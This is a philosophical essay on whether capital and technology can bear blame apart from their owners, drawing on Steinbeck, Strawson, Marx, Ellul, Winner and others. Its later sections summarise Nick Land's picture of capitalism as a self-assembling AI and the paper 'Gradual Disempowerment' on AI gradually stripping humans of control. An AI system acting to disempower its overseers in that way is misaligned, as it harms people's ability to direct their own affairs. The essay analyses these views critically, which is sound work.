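# Whether Capital and Technological Systems Can Be Blamed Apart from Their Owners and Operators

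## What it takes to be blamed

To be morally responsible is to be capable of deserving praise or blame for what one does. Philosophers have mostly studied the simple case in which one person wrongs another, but much of the harm people suffer in a modern economy is different. When a mill closes or a rent doubles, everyone involved can say, often truthfully, that they had little choice. People looking for a culprit may blame greedy owners, the company, or the system as a whole, by which they may mean technology or capital (wealth invested to yield more wealth, and the economy-wide process that such investments add up to). The same dispute now arises over artificial intelligence, where different people often build, deploy, operate and own a system.

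The best-known scene of this difficulty is in chapter 5 of John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), a novel about Oklahoma farmers who lose their land and go west. San José State University's synopsis of the novel describes the chapter as one of those that leave the central family aside to show how powerless tenants in general were against landowners. Spokesmen for the owners tell the tenants to leave because one man on a tractor can replace twelve or fourteen families. Later, a tenant whose house stands in a tractor's path threatens to shoot the driver, a neighbour's son who earns three dollars a day. The driver replies that the tenant would be killing the wrong person, because another man would be on the tractor long before the tenant hanged. The man who gave the driver his orders got them from the bank and would have lost his own job if he had refused. The tenant proposes going after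 the bank's president and directors, but the driver has heard that the bank takes orders from the East, where someone has told it to make the land pay or close. When the tenant asks, "Who can we shoot?", the driver answers that maybe there is nobody to shoot, and that maybe "the property's doing it".

In this exchange, persons, an organisation and a system are all candidates for blame. The persons are the driver, his superior, the president, the directors and whoever gives orders in the East. The organisation is the bank. The owners' spokesmen insist that it is more than its staff, because every man in it hates what it does and it does it anyway. The tenants answer that a bank is only made of men. Philosophers still argue over whether a company can be an agent in its own right. The system appears as "the property", or as what the narrator calls the mathematics, meaning the poor soil, the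 price of cotton, the interest due and the profit without which the bank would fail.

Steinbeck gives some reason to be wary of that last candidate. He writes that a few of the owners' men worshipped the mathematics because it was a refuge from thought and feeling. The tenant does not accept it either, or not as the driver means it. He says that this is not like lightning or an earthquake, because men made it and so men can change it. His reply rules out resignation, but it does not show that anyone is to blame. People may be able to change an arrangement that is not their fault, just as a farmer may be able to drain a wet field he did not flood.

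### Cause, fault and liability

Part of the trouble is that "to blame" can mean two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the examples of a hurricane that is to blame for wrecking a harbour and a cat that is to blame for knocking over a vase. These are cases of causal responsibility, which means having brought about an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. Moral blame is holding someone at fault for a wrong, with the resentment, demand for an answer or censure that goes with it. A lodger who smashes the vase to spite his landlady deserves moral blame, but the cat doesn't, even though both caused the same damage. Moral blame can also end while causal responsibility remains. Pamela Hieronymi, a philosopher cited in the encyclopedia, points out that a landlady who forgives her lodger gives up her resentment but still believes, correctly, that he broke the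 vase.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and it can exist without moral fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* gives the example of parents, whom Anglo-American law sometimes holds liable for their minor children's acts. If a child breaks a vase, the parents may have to pay for it even if they supervised the child as well as anyone could. The philosopher Joel Feinberg classed this as vicarious liability, in which one party answers for another's act. Vicarious liability also exists outside the courts. The US Navy has cancelled shore leave for a ship's whole enlisted crew because several sailors misbehaved, although nobody thought the rest of the crew had done anything wrong.

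These distinctions settle some disputes. "The system did it" can be true as a claim about cause and still leave open whether anyone was at fault. A legislature can make a company pay for damage without deciding whether a company has a conscience.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what blaming someone involves beyond the claim that they caused something. Some take it to be a judgment, for instance that the person has shown ill will. The standard objection is that a criminal's accomplice could make that judgment and still admire the crime. R. Jay Wallace holds that a person who blames must feel an emotion such as resentment or indignation. George Sher disagrees, arguing that we can blame Nero for the burning of Rome and feel nothing. Defenders of the emotional view reply that this is only judging Nero blameworthy. T. M. Scanlon holds that blame is a change in how one relates to someone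 who has damaged the relationship, a view that is hard to apply to a stranger who steals a car. Others think of blame as protest.

None of these theories is generally accepted. But they differ less about what can be blamed than about what blaming involves, since ill will requires someone who holds it, a damaged relationship requires someone who is part of it, and a protest requires someone to address. A hurricane cannot fill any of these roles. Anyone who says that capital is to blame, and means more than that it caused the harm, therefore has to explain what in capital could fill them.

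### Resentment and precaution

The emotional view goes back to the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he observed that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I won't resent him in the same way. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses reactive attitudes. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, defines them as attitudes that respond to the quality of will, good, ill or indifferent, that people show towards each other and themselves. The injured party feels resentment, a bystander feels indignation on another's behalf, and guilt is the corresponding attitude towards oneself. On Strawson's account, all these attitudes rest on a demand that people show one another some degree of goodwill.

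He contrasted this with what he called the objective attitude, in which we regard someone as a thing to manage, treat, train or avoid. This attitude can include fear, disgust or pity, but not resentment or gratitude. We may fight or even negotiate with a person we see wholly this way, but we cannot quarrel or reason with him.

People can take precautions against something without blaming it. They board up their windows before a storm and put a guard on a circular saw without blaming the storm or the saw. But taking precautions against something does not imply that it is innocent. Strawson noted that we can also take the objective view of normal adults, as an aid to policy or for relief from the strain of dealing with them. A regulator may limit what a bank can lend without judging the bankers. Precautions alone can achieve much of what people hope to gain by blaming a system, above all an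 end to the harm.

Strawson also sorted the pleas people make when accused into two groups. Philosophers now usually call the first group excuses, which include "he didn't know", "he was pushed" and "they left him no alternative". Someone who accepts an excuse still regards the other person as fully responsible in general, and drops the resentment only over this injury. The second group, exemptions, includes "he's only a child" and "he's a hopeless schizophrenic". Someone who accepts an exemption stops regarding the person as a proper object of resentment, for the time being or altogether.

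Nearly every plea in Steinbeck's chapter is an excuse. The driver has children to feed, and the man above him would lose his own job. Neither claims to be incapable of telling right from wrong, so the tenant can judge how good their excuses are. But the driver ends with a different kind of claim, that the thing may not be men at all. If he is right, the tenant has no one there to resent and can only work out how the thing operates and how to stop it.

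Even if market forces explain what the bankers did, that alone does not excuse them. Strawson's lecture supports this point, although he was addressing determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens. He argues that we suspend resentment towards the deranged because they cannot take part in ordinary human relationships, not because their conduct has causes, and that this incapacity could not be everyone's condition. Strawson knew that some readers would think he had described our habits without justifying them. He answered that our commitment to attitudes such as resentment is part of the framework of human life and is not open to review as a whole, which will not satisfy everyone. Pressure from rivals and creditors may still excuse a banker, but whether or not Strawson's answer succeeds, anyone who claims this must show that the pressure was of a kind that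 excuses, not only that it explains his conduct.

### Agents and moral agents

An agent is a system organised to pursue goals, guided by representations of its surroundings. It tends to achieve its goals as circumstances vary, and its representations are internal states that register how things are and can be mistaken. A dog that sees a squirrel run behind a shed may go round the other side to meet it. If the squirrel has doubled back, the dog arrives at the wrong place, and the mistake is good evidence that the dog was acting on a representation of where the squirrel was. A hurricane draws energy from warm water but has no representation of the water that could be mistaken. The definition does not require a living body, so one can ask whether a company, or even a market, is an agent.

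A moral agent is an agent that can grasp moral reasons and govern its conduct by them, and so can deserve praise or blame. For a more exact test one can turn to the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose essay *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) gives three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

- **Value relevance.** The agent faces a choice between options that differ morally.
- **Value judgment.** The agent has the understanding, and the access to evidence, that it needs to judge what the options are worth.
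- **Value sensitivity.** The agent has the control that it needs to choose on the basis of that judgment.

Pettit described the last two from the accuser's side in a later lecture, *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do*. If I hold you responsible, I assume that you share enough of my standards to understand the charge, and that you could have done otherwise, so that the failure is yours.

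If a storm breaks someone's greenhouse, it fails the test for blame at once, because a storm is not an agent and chooses nothing. If a dog crashes through the greenhouse chasing a cat, the dog is an agent, with a goal and a fair idea of where the cat is. It arguably has options too, one of them worse for the greenhouse's owner. But it cannot judge those options morally, so it has no moral judgment to act on. The dog's owner may scold it, and that may work as training.

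A four-year-old who throws a stone is a harder case. She may know that breaking things is wrong but have little idea what a greenhouse costs or why anyone would mind, and she has little control over her impulses. Strawson thought that parents' attitudes towards such a child can be neither purely objective nor purely reactive. They treat her partly as someone to train and partly as someone to reproach, and the balance shifts as she grows. An adult who throws the stone meets all three conditions unless there is a particular reason to think otherwise, such as that he was delirious or thought the greenhouse was his and was clearing it for scrap.

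An agent can meet these conditions to different degrees, as the example of the child shows. Pettit exempts an agent from blame if the capacity to judge or to act on judgment is missing altogether. An agent whose capacity is only impaired has an excuse, which may show that acting well would have been hard without showing that it was impossible.

The conditions also concern what an agent can do, whether or not it does it. When the tenant asks the driver whether it is right that nearly a hundred people should take to the roads for his three dollars a day, the driver says that he "can't think of that". He plainly can, since he understands the question and has decided that he needs the wage too much to consider it. He therefore meets the condition on judgment. His poverty is a strong excuse for taking the job, but a weaker one for caving in a house before the family has left, in an "accident"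 that may earn him an extra couple of dollars. He says that another man would soon be on the tractor, which suggests that his refusal would do little good but does not show that he lacks control over his own actions.

Someone who passes the test is fit for blame but not necessarily guilty. Everyone in the driver's chain of command would presumably pass, though some of them may have done nothing very wrong. The tenant also doesn't have to find a single person to blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a passage on group wrongdoing, denies that there is a fixed quantity of responsibility to divide. In an example from Michael Zimmerman, several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle, and Zimmerman holds that each is fully responsible, however many others were pushing. If that is right, and if a bank can be at fault at all, finding fault with the bank would not by itself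 reduce the fault of its president.

There are two rival accounts of harms like these evictions. On the greed-of-owners account, the harms come from the motives of those who own and run an economic or technical system, so those people are to blame. On the system account, the harms come from how the system works and would persist under owners with better motives.

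## Capital and technology described as systems that drive themselves

Anyone who holds the system account has to explain how an economy could keep producing harm that nobody in it wants. Karl Marx gave the best-known explanation in the first volume of *Capital* (1867), and much later talk of what capital "wants" or "demands" goes back to a few pages near the start of the book. Other writers have described technology in similar terms, and some recent ones treat capital and technology as a single process. These writers differ over how literally to take this language, and few say outright whom they blame.

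### How £100 becomes £110

In *The General Formula for Capital*, the fourth chapter of *Capital*, Marx compares two ways people use money. A peasant sells corn for £3 and buys clothes, which Marx writes as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. Once the peasant has the clothes, the transaction is finished. If he sells more corn next month, that is a new transaction with its own purpose. A merchant buys 2,000 lb of cotton for £100 in order to sell it again, which gives M–C–M.

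The peasant gains something even if his corn and the clothes are worth the same, because they differ in kind. Sums of money differ only in amount, so it would be absurd to turn £100 into cotton and the cotton back into £100. A miser who kept his £100 at home would get the same result with less risk. The merchant's purchase makes sense only if he sells the cotton for more, say £110. Marx writes the full formula as M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM, and calls ΔM, here £10, surplus value. Money becomes capital when someone advances it to get back more than he laid out.

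The merchant then has to decide what to do with the £110. If he spends it on clothes, it stops being capital, and if he locks it in a chest, it will never grow. But any reason he had for laying out £100 is an equally good reason for laying out £110. The extra £10 merges with the original sum, and the merchant is back where he started. At the same rate of profit, the next round would bring him £121, and the tenth would leave him with about £259. A peasant can have enough clothes, but no amount is enough for the merchant's purpose. Marx concludes that the circulation of capital has no limits. In a footnote he cites Aristotle, who had contrasted household management, which aims at a livelihood and so has a natural end, with the art of making money, which has none.

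This argument shows that the merchant has no reason to stop, but not that he has to continue. Marx writes that the inducement to enlarge the £110 exists "if, then, the expansion of value is once aimed at", so someone must first have that aim. To show that the merchant can't stop, Marx needs a further premise, which he adds later in the book in a passage that *Mind Control Without Controller* (Degen, 2025) quotes. There he argues that free competition turns the inner laws of capitalist production into external laws that each capitalist has to obey. A merchant without rivals could retire on £110, but a mill owner may be ruined if he stops reinvesting while his rivals put their profits into faster looms.

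*Reconfiguring Historical Time*, an essay on the historian Moishe Postone, explains how this pressure builds up. Suppose an hour's work in a weaving mill normally yields ten yards of cloth, and one firm buys a machine that yields twenty. While the old price lasts, that firm earns twice as much per hour as its rivals. They buy the machine too, to stay in business, and the price of a yard falls until an hour's cloth brings in no more than it did before. Every firm must now weave twenty yards to earn what ten used to earn. Postone calls this the treadmill effect. His version depends on Marx's theory that the value of a good reflects the average labour time needed to make it, which most economists reject. The general point doesn't require that theory, since competition would also lower the price on ordinary assumptions, though not necessarily by half.

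Marx's chapter calls the owner the "conscious representative" of the circuit. He functions as a capitalist only so far as the pursuit of more wealth is his sole motive, and to that extent he is "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". Marx describes the capitalist as a rational miser with boundless greed, but he attaches the greed to the role, and the man who fills it may feel quite differently about his work. As Degen notes, an entrepreneur may sincerely believe that his product is useful to society and still have to compete like everyone else. In the preface to *Capital*, Marx accordingly declines to hold individuals responsible for relations that have made them what they are.

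In this passage, the consciousness and the will belong to the owner, which matters for blame. If ill will requires someone who holds it, then in the circuit as Marx describes it here, only the people who run it could do so.

### The phrase "automatic subject"

A little further on, Marx seems to make a stronger claim. He writes that value keeps changing from money into goods and back again without being lost, and so turns into "ein automatisches Subjekt", an automatic subject. The first English translation says only that value "assumes an automatically active character", and it uses "active factor" where the German calls value the subject of a process. Samuel Moore and Edward Aveling produced that translation in 1887 under the supervision of Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels, and it remained standard until Ben Fowkes's version of 1976 (The Nation, 2025). "Automatic subject" is now the usual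 rendering.

Both words are open to more than one reading. A subject can be someone who thinks and acts, or whatever a process happens to, as a patient is the subject of an operation. An automaton moves by itself, but someone else has determined what it will do. Marx's tone adds to the ambiguity. He writes that value has acquired an "occult quality" of adding value to itself, that it has living offspring or at least lays golden eggs, and that the £100 and the £10 are related like the Father and the Son. He may be mocking the way financiers talk, or he may be making a serious claim in figurative language.

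Bensch argues in *Zum „Automatischen Subjekt“* that Marx chose the words "substance" and "subject" deliberately, and not as metaphor or irony, because they allude to a philosophical tradition that ends in G. W. F. Hegel. Micaloni (2024), in *Automatic subject*, calls the analogy between capital and such a subject a widely shared assumption in recent critical writing. Some who share it hold that capital really is a subject, others that it only behaves as if it had a goal, and others that its apparent agency is an illusion that Marx set out to expose.

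### Capital as a real subject

Hegel held that history is the work of *Geist*, or spirit, a single subject that makes the social world and gradually comes to know itself in what it has made. The Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács later identified this subject with the working class, which he thought would realise itself by overthrowing capitalism. Postone (2003), in *Lukács and the Dialectical Critique of Capitalism*, argues that Marx had identified the subject with capital.

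Postone's case rests on a change in Marx's vocabulary. In 1845 Marx criticised Hegel's talk of a "substance" that is also a "subject", but in *Capital* he uses such terms himself. He writes that the substance of value is abstract human labour, and then describes value as a self-moving substance and the subject of its own growth. Postone infers that Marx now believed that something with the attributes of Hegel's spirit exists, though only under capitalism. Postone identifies it with a set of social relations rather than a group of people. People create these relations by what they do, but the relations then constrain them and develop in a direction that none of them has willed.

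If this is right, changing the owners would not be enough. Postone criticises what he calls traditional Marxism for treating private property and the market as the heart of capitalism, and industry as a neutral technique that better owners could use for everyone's benefit. *After Marxism*, Jay's review of Postone's main book, quotes Postone's conclusion that overcoming alienation requires abolishing the "self-moving Subject (capital)" and the kind of labour that sustains it. This is a strong version of the system account because it implies that even workers who owned the factories might keep the treadmill going.

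Blunden (2005) objects that Marx never used "subject" to mean a historical or social agent, except once or twice when ridiculing Hegel. The word does appear in the passage Postone relies on, so the dispute is about what it means there. Calling value the subject of a process of growth may mean only that value is what grows, and Moore and Aveling's translation, "active factor", is close to that. Readers probably cannot tell from the text of *Capital* which meaning Marx intended.

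Even if Postone has read Marx correctly, the subject he describes lacks most of what people ordinarily mean by "subject." He calls it "blind," says it has no self-consciousness, and warns against confusing it with subjectivity. Such a thing cannot hold anyone in contempt or answer a complaint. His literal reading therefore moves attention from the owners to something that is not blameworthy.

Arthur (2022) goes further in *The Spectre of Capital*, calling capital the "spectral subject" of modernity. He asks readers to judge this idea on its merits, whether or not it is what Marx or Hegel meant. His argument starts from exchange. When people trade a coat for money, they disregard everything about it except its worth. They do this in practice, whatever they are thinking, so the abstraction exists in the market itself. Money then gives worth a form of its own, and capital is worth that increases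 itself. Arthur thinks these forms build on one another as the categories of Hegel's logic do, which were supposed to generate a whole world out of pure thought. In his view, Hegel's philosophy therefore describes capital accurately, even though it is false as an account of the universe.

He anticipates the objection that something so ghostly could not do anything. He answers, "It acts therefore it exists", and argues that nobody can describe what is going on in a factory without mentioning the increase of money. But this does not establish who is acting. Nobody can describe a football match without mentioning goals either, and the players are the ones trying to score them. The aim of making money might likewise belong to managers and shareholders, or be written into the contracts and accounts they work with.

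Arthur also describes the limits of capital's power. Capital cannot produce land or workers, and it has to extract work from people who may resist. Some of the harms he describes require no malice. The price of timber in much of the world reflects how long it takes to cut down a tree, not how long it takes to grow one, so a logging firm can strip a forest without any sign of a problem in its accounts.

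In his most useful case for the dispute over greedy owners, Arthur imagines that a punitive inheritance tax has removed individual capitalists and left all shares with insurers, unit trusts and pension funds, which run them for the benefit of ordinary savers. He thinks the relation between capital and labour would not change, because managers would still run the factories as profit required. He asserts this more than he proves it, since savers who also worked in those factories might accept a lower return. If he is right, though, the harm could continue without any rich owners. Even then, the fund managers would not necessarily be blameless, because each of them would be making decisions and could give reasons for them.

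### Capital as if it had a goal

A more modest view is that capital behaves as if it had a goal, whether or not it is a subject. The treadmill could produce this behavior. A firm whose money grows can buy more machines and hire more people, while a firm whose money shrinks loses control of both. Over time, resources pass to those who make money grow, including some who would rather have done something else. Someone who assumed that "capital wants to expand" would therefore often predict events correctly, even if nobody planned the result.

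Degen compares this to a cybernetic system, one that regulates itself through feedback. The term comes from the Greek word for steersman, and he describes capital as steering without one. His example is the social media feed. Platforms make their money from advertising, so they earn more the longer people stay. Posts that provoke strong feelings keep people there, so the ranking algorithm puts them first. Public debate gets angrier as a result, without any publisher having chosen that editorial line.

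The example also shows how this way of talking can go too far. The companies decide what their algorithms maximise, and Degen grants that being able to change those settings unilaterally is central to their power. He answers that they choose under pressure to make a profit. That pressure may be a good explanation, but somebody at the company approved the ranking rule, so people do direct the system at that level, even if they have less freedom than their critics suppose.

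One objection to the as-if view is that it claims very little, since even water runs downhill as if it were looking for the sea. Whether capital meets the fuller definition of an agent is a separate question. Crashes are also evidence against attributing a single goal to the whole economy, which may have no plan for growth even if each firm does. In a crash, firms that are each trying to protect their own money together destroy a great deal of it. According to Postone, Lukács thought such crises reveal capitalism to be an irrational whole made up of highly rational parts.

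### The illusion that Marx called fetishism

Marx gives a reason to distrust all talk of capital's agency. He wrote that in religion, things people have made up in their heads seem to have lives of their own, and that in a market the same happens with things they have made with their hands. He called this fetishism. A loaf's price looks like a property of the loaf, as its weight is, but the price exists only because bakers, millers and everyone else divide up their work by selling things to one another. According to Degen, the illusion arises because people lose sight of the process that connects them, so a relation between people looks like a relation between things.

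Interest is the clearest case of capital seeming to grow by itself. Someone lends £100 and later receives £110. On Marx's account, the borrower used the loan to buy materials and hire workers, and paid the workers less than the value their work added. The lender sees none of this, so M–C–M′ looks like M–M′. The Charnel-House's *Capital as subject and the existence of labor* (2016) quotes a manuscript of 1863 in which Marx makes the point more generally. He argues that past labour, stored up in machines and materials, comes to rule over the living labour of the people who use them, and that subject and object change places.

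Several interpreters conclude that "automatic subject" is part of the illusion. Rebecca Carson, in Animate Assembly's *Capital*, writes that for Marx capital's agency is always an appearance that hides a social relation, and she compares it to animation, in which still pictures seem to move. Behre and Rakowitz's *Automatski subjekt* (2001), the Croatian text of a German lecture, opens with an example of the opposite view, that capital has actually become the driving law that people for centuries dimly imagined as God. According to Sommer and Wolf's reply, *Kapital kao “automatski subjekt” i jedinstvo prikaza i kritike*, Behre and Rakowitz hold that Marx made this upside-down idea intelligible and thereby destroyed it, and that he never thought it an adequate description.

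The difficulty for this reading is that the illusion persists even after people recognize it. Degen notes that, for Marx, fetishism is inseparable from production for the market, so education alone cannot remove it. A family that understands the theory must still pay its mortgage or risk eviction. Carson's comparison with animation fails here, because animated figures cannot put anyone under such pressure. The pressure is real, and the theory of fetishism corrects the account of its source. It comes from what people do to one another when they lend, buy, hire and enforce contracts, and capital has no power apart from that. Degen draws this conclusion when he says that the automatic subject is not a non-human actor alongside human ones.

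Of the three interpretations, this one best supports holding people responsible. If what looks like the agency of capital is really human activity, Steinbeck's tenant was right to suspect that "the property's doing it" is a mistake. But this interpretation does not identify which people are to blame. Degen criticises a way of organising society, and explicitly not the capitalist as a person.

He also extends the idea to artificial intelligence, arguing that people credit a language model with a mind of its own partly because they cannot see the human work that went into it. He mentions the translators whose texts companies have collected without payment, and the low-paid workers who label data through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. This hidden labour is a good reason to ask who has a claim on the profits, but a weaker reason to deny that a finished system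 can act, since people also owe most of what they know to other people's work.

### Technology as a force of its own

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, wrote in *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954) that it was useless to rail against capitalism because the machine, not capitalism, had created the modern world. His term "technique" covers not only machinery but every method that people have arrived at by reasoning and that is the most efficient available, including methods of bookkeeping, advertising and athletic training.

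Ellul thought that technique develops without direction. Once engineers have measured two methods and found one more efficient, he argued, there is nothing left to choose, and a machine could make the selection as well as a person. Technique also grows out of its own earlier results, a process he called self-augmentation. Thousands of people make small improvements, mostly without knowing of each other, and an advance in one field can be used in others. Techniques also cause problems that only further techniques can solve. Cars bring traffic jams, for example, and cities respond with signals and then with computers to time the signals. Ellul's two laws of this growth were that it is irreversible within a civilisation and that it proceeds geometrically, because each new method can combine with all the existing ones. He called the outcome the autonomy of technique, meaning that technical success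 had become its own standard and that politics and morality no longer limited technique.

Ellul described a tendency and allowed for exceptions. In a foreword to the American edition, he wrote that he did not deny individual freedom, but did deny that it showed up at the level of whole societies. If enough people saw what was happening and determined to resist, his forecast would be wrong. He assigns hardly any blame for the process, but his concession allows for some, since people who could resist and don't can at least be asked why.

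The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He was interested in how people lose control of things they have made, though he did not think machines have wills. One way is drift, in which many separate innovations interact and produce results nobody foresaw. Another is reverse adaptation, his term for people adjusting their ends to suit the means they already have. For instance, a school that can cheaply score multiple-choice tests may come to value what such tests measure. Large systems also need certain conditions to keep working, so a country that has come to depend on cars must keep supplying roads and fuel.

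Unlike Ellul, Winner wrote directly about responsibility. He observed that everyone in a complex technical system has a plausible excuse, because each person handles a small part, follows a procedure and knows little about the rest. The idea of a moral agent then begins to break down, which he did not welcome. In his reading of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Victor's real failing is that he brings a creature to life and then abandons it, with no thought for how it will live in the world. Winner thought that modern societies treat their inventions in much the same way, so he was criticizing the makers.

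The most influential reply came from sociologists who studied how particular technologies took their final form. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker found that different groups had wanted different things from the bicycle, so the high-wheeled penny-farthing was not just a crude first attempt that engineering naturally improved into the low modern frame. Athletic young men found the high wheel fast and impressive, and the danger was part of the attraction, while women and older riders found it unsafe. The air-filled tyre began as a cure for vibration, which sporting cyclists did not mind, and they made fun of it until riders using it started winning races. Until these groups settled what a bicycle was for, no one could say which design was the most efficient.

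This addresses the weakest point in Ellul's case. A method is efficient only relative to a goal and a way of measuring efficiency, and people have to supply both. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg built a political argument on this. He holds that engineers absorb the values of whoever prevailed in earlier disputes, then see those values as mere technical requirements. In one of his examples, American steamboat boilers exploded for decades and killed thousands of people before Congress imposed safety standards in 1852. Afterwards, engineers took the safety requirements as part of what a boiler was, and none regarded the thicker walls as a sacrifice of efficiency.

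In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), Winner criticized the sociologists for following the groups who had a say in a design, neglecting the people who had none, and taking little interest in what a technology did once it was in use. The two sides are partly describing different stages of a technology. Pinch and Bijker studied a young technology that a workshop could still redesign, whereas Ellul and Winner mostly had mature systems in mind. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power networks, proposed a compromise in which society shapes a system while it is new, and the system acquires momentum as money, jobs and habits come to depend on it. If so, blame for a harmful design belongs mainly with those who had influence while it was still easy to change. Later users have more of an excuse, though the law can change even an established design, as it did with the boilers.

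### Capital and technology as one process

The British philosopher Nick Land went much further than Marx or Ellul in describing such a process as alive. In his essays of the 1990s, he treated markets and machines as parts of one accelerating circuit, in which commerce funds better technology, which in turn speeds up commerce. *Machinic Desire* (1993) presents the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. In later writings, he argued that capitalism and artificial intelligence are fundamentally the same thing.

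Without the science fiction, Land's argument is about positive feedback, in which each change leads to a larger one in the same direction. This is a reasonable description of some periods of economic growth, but it does not show that an intelligence is at work, because a forest fire also grows through positive feedback. Land has no interest in blaming capital for what it does to people. He regards moral objections as human attempts to slow the process, and he does not expect them to succeed.

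Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, adopted Land's vocabulary in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine" and uses it for the combination of markets and innovation, which he thinks spirals upward without end. Unlike Land, who describes an invader, Andreessen thinks the machine serves humanity. He argues that technology lowers prices, people find new things to want, and the resulting demand pays for more technology. The manifesto gives little argument for this change from Land's view beyond the past record of economic growth.

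Andreessen blames those who would slow the machine down. He claims that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths a form of murder. This is hard to reconcile with the picture of a machine that never stops. If regulators can halt it and be guilty of the consequences, then investors and engineers can also change its course and are answerable for both the harm and the good it does.

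*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, makes a more careful case, without the mythology. It argues that voting and consumer choice are part of the reason economies and states serve people as well as they do, but that much of the reason is that they depend on people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and being needed gives people some power to bargain. AI that does the same work more cheaply would remove that dependence. No single company would have to intend this result. Each would replace some of its staff because its competitors were doing so, and officials would let machines make decisions because the machines were faster.

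Kulveit and his colleagues compare this with states funded by oil. A government that gets its income from oil has less need of its citizens' work and taxes, and such governments have often paid less attention to what their citizens want. They also argue that the losses would reinforce one another. Businesses that no longer relied on people could spend their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would leave people less able to correct the economy. The process could end with humanity permanently unable to direct its own affairs, even if no AI system ever rebelled.

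In the Marxist accounts, by contrast, capital depends on workers even as it dominates them. Arthur says that an economy where robots had replaced every worker would still produce a surplus but would no longer be capitalist by his definition. Yet the merchant's circuit from £100 to £110 could continue, because it doesn't require people to make the cotton. Kulveit and his colleagues worry about this kind of circuit, which keeps growing after most people have stopped being useful to it.

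People who lost their jobs might still own shares and have votes, and could use both to claim part of what the machines produced. *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that property and votes are only as secure as the institutions that uphold them, and that those institutions would be losing their reasons to respond to them. The paper does not estimate how likely this is. Much depends on whether people would act while they still could, and the measures the paper suggests include tracking how much influence humans retain and limiting what AI systems may decide.

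The paper says almost nothing about fault. It describes ordinary managers, customers and officials responding to competition, and aims to change their incentives. But a company or government that has read the forecast and goes ahead anyway can no longer claim ignorance, though it can still claim that it had no alternative.

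## Greedy owners or competitive pressure

People who blame greedy owners seldom set out their reasoning, but it usually runs like this:

1. The harm flows from the owners' motives.
2. Better owners in the same position would have acted otherwise.
3. So the owners are to blame.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about better owners, because greed is too common to explain much by itself. The German sociologist Max Weber remarked that waiters, coachmen, gamblers and beggars in every age and country have wanted as much money as they could get. If so, something else must explain why one trade injures its workers and another doesn't. An owner's greed also makes no difference if a generous owner would have had to do the same.

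Marx thought this was the normal situation. In his preface to *Capital*, he says he does not paint the capitalist and the landlord in rosy colours, but deals with individuals only as "personifications of economic categories". His refusal to hold them responsible means only that a mill owner is not to blame for living in a world of mills, wages and rivals. Readers often take it as a general pardon, but Marx does not say the owner is innocent of everything he does in his mill, and elsewhere in the book he freely insults manufacturers.

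Marx argues against the claim about better owners in his chapter on the working day. After many pages on overworked children and early deaths, he writes that none of this depends on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist", and attributes it instead to the "external coercive laws" of competition. His best evidence is in a footnote. In 1863, 26 firms with potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law to limit children's working hours. They deplored the existing conditions but said that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent them. The petition may have been self-interested, since a law would also have burdened Wedgwood's smaller rivals, perhaps more heavily than Wedgwood. Even so, it is hard to attribute the harm to greed when employers were asking Parliament to restrain them.

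Marx later added a case that shows why the potters distrusted voluntary agreements. When cotton became expensive, the mill owners of Blackburn agreed to shorten hours for a fixed period, which ended in November 1871. The wealthier firms, which both spun and wove, used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for the campaign.

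Weber drew a more sweeping moral conclusion than Marx. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he wrote that the "masterless slavery" in which capitalism entangles the worker or the mortgage debtor is open to ethical debate as an institution, but the conduct of the individuals involved is in principle not, since they must follow the market or face economic ruin. He contrasted this with actual slavery, in which a master could treat his slave well or badly, so a priest could at least preach to him, whereas the holders of mortgage bonds change from week to week and never meet the debtors.

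Weber's conclusion applies only to owners who would be ruined if they behaved better. The conduct of a bondholder or mill owner who could have behaved better and stayed in business is still open to ethical debate, so it matters how many owners are in that position.

### Swapping the owner

One way to tell whether a harm comes from an owner's greed or from competitive pressure is to ask whether it would persist if a decent person took over with the same customers, rivals and debts. The old owner's motives made the difference only if the harm would stop.

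Suppose a workshop takes in 100 a year and spends 95, leaving its owner 5. Guards on the presses would prevent most injuries and cost 3 a year. A greedy owner refuses to buy them and keeps the 5, while a decent one buys them and keeps 2. Now suppose that dust from the work also damages people's lungs, and that an extraction system would cost 8 a year. Even without the guards, a decent owner who installed it would lose 3 a year until she closed, and her customers would go to a workshop with the same dust and no extraction. Whether the presses have guards therefore depends on the owner's motives, but competition prevents even a decent owner from keeping the air clean.

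The difference lies in the owner's slack, which is the room she has to act differently without going out of business. Here it is 5. Blame for a harm varies with slack. Having no slack is a good excuse for leaving the presses unguarded, but an owner with plenty has no such excuse. Most owners are in between, and they usually have more than two options. If a fan costing 4 would remove half of the dust, an owner who can afford the fan but not the extraction system is still at fault for doing nothing about the air. But after paying 3 for the guards, the decent owner has only 2 left and cannot buy the fan, so she has an excuse that her greedy predecessor lacked.

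Several things make slack hard to measure. If investors will withdraw their money unless they receive 4 a year, the workshop has a slack of 1, and the test must then be applied to the investors, by asking whether more patient ones could have afforded to accept less. Slack also shrinks over time if rivals spend the money they save on safety guards on faster machines, as in Postone's treadmill effect. It grows if customers will pay extra for goods from a safe workshop.

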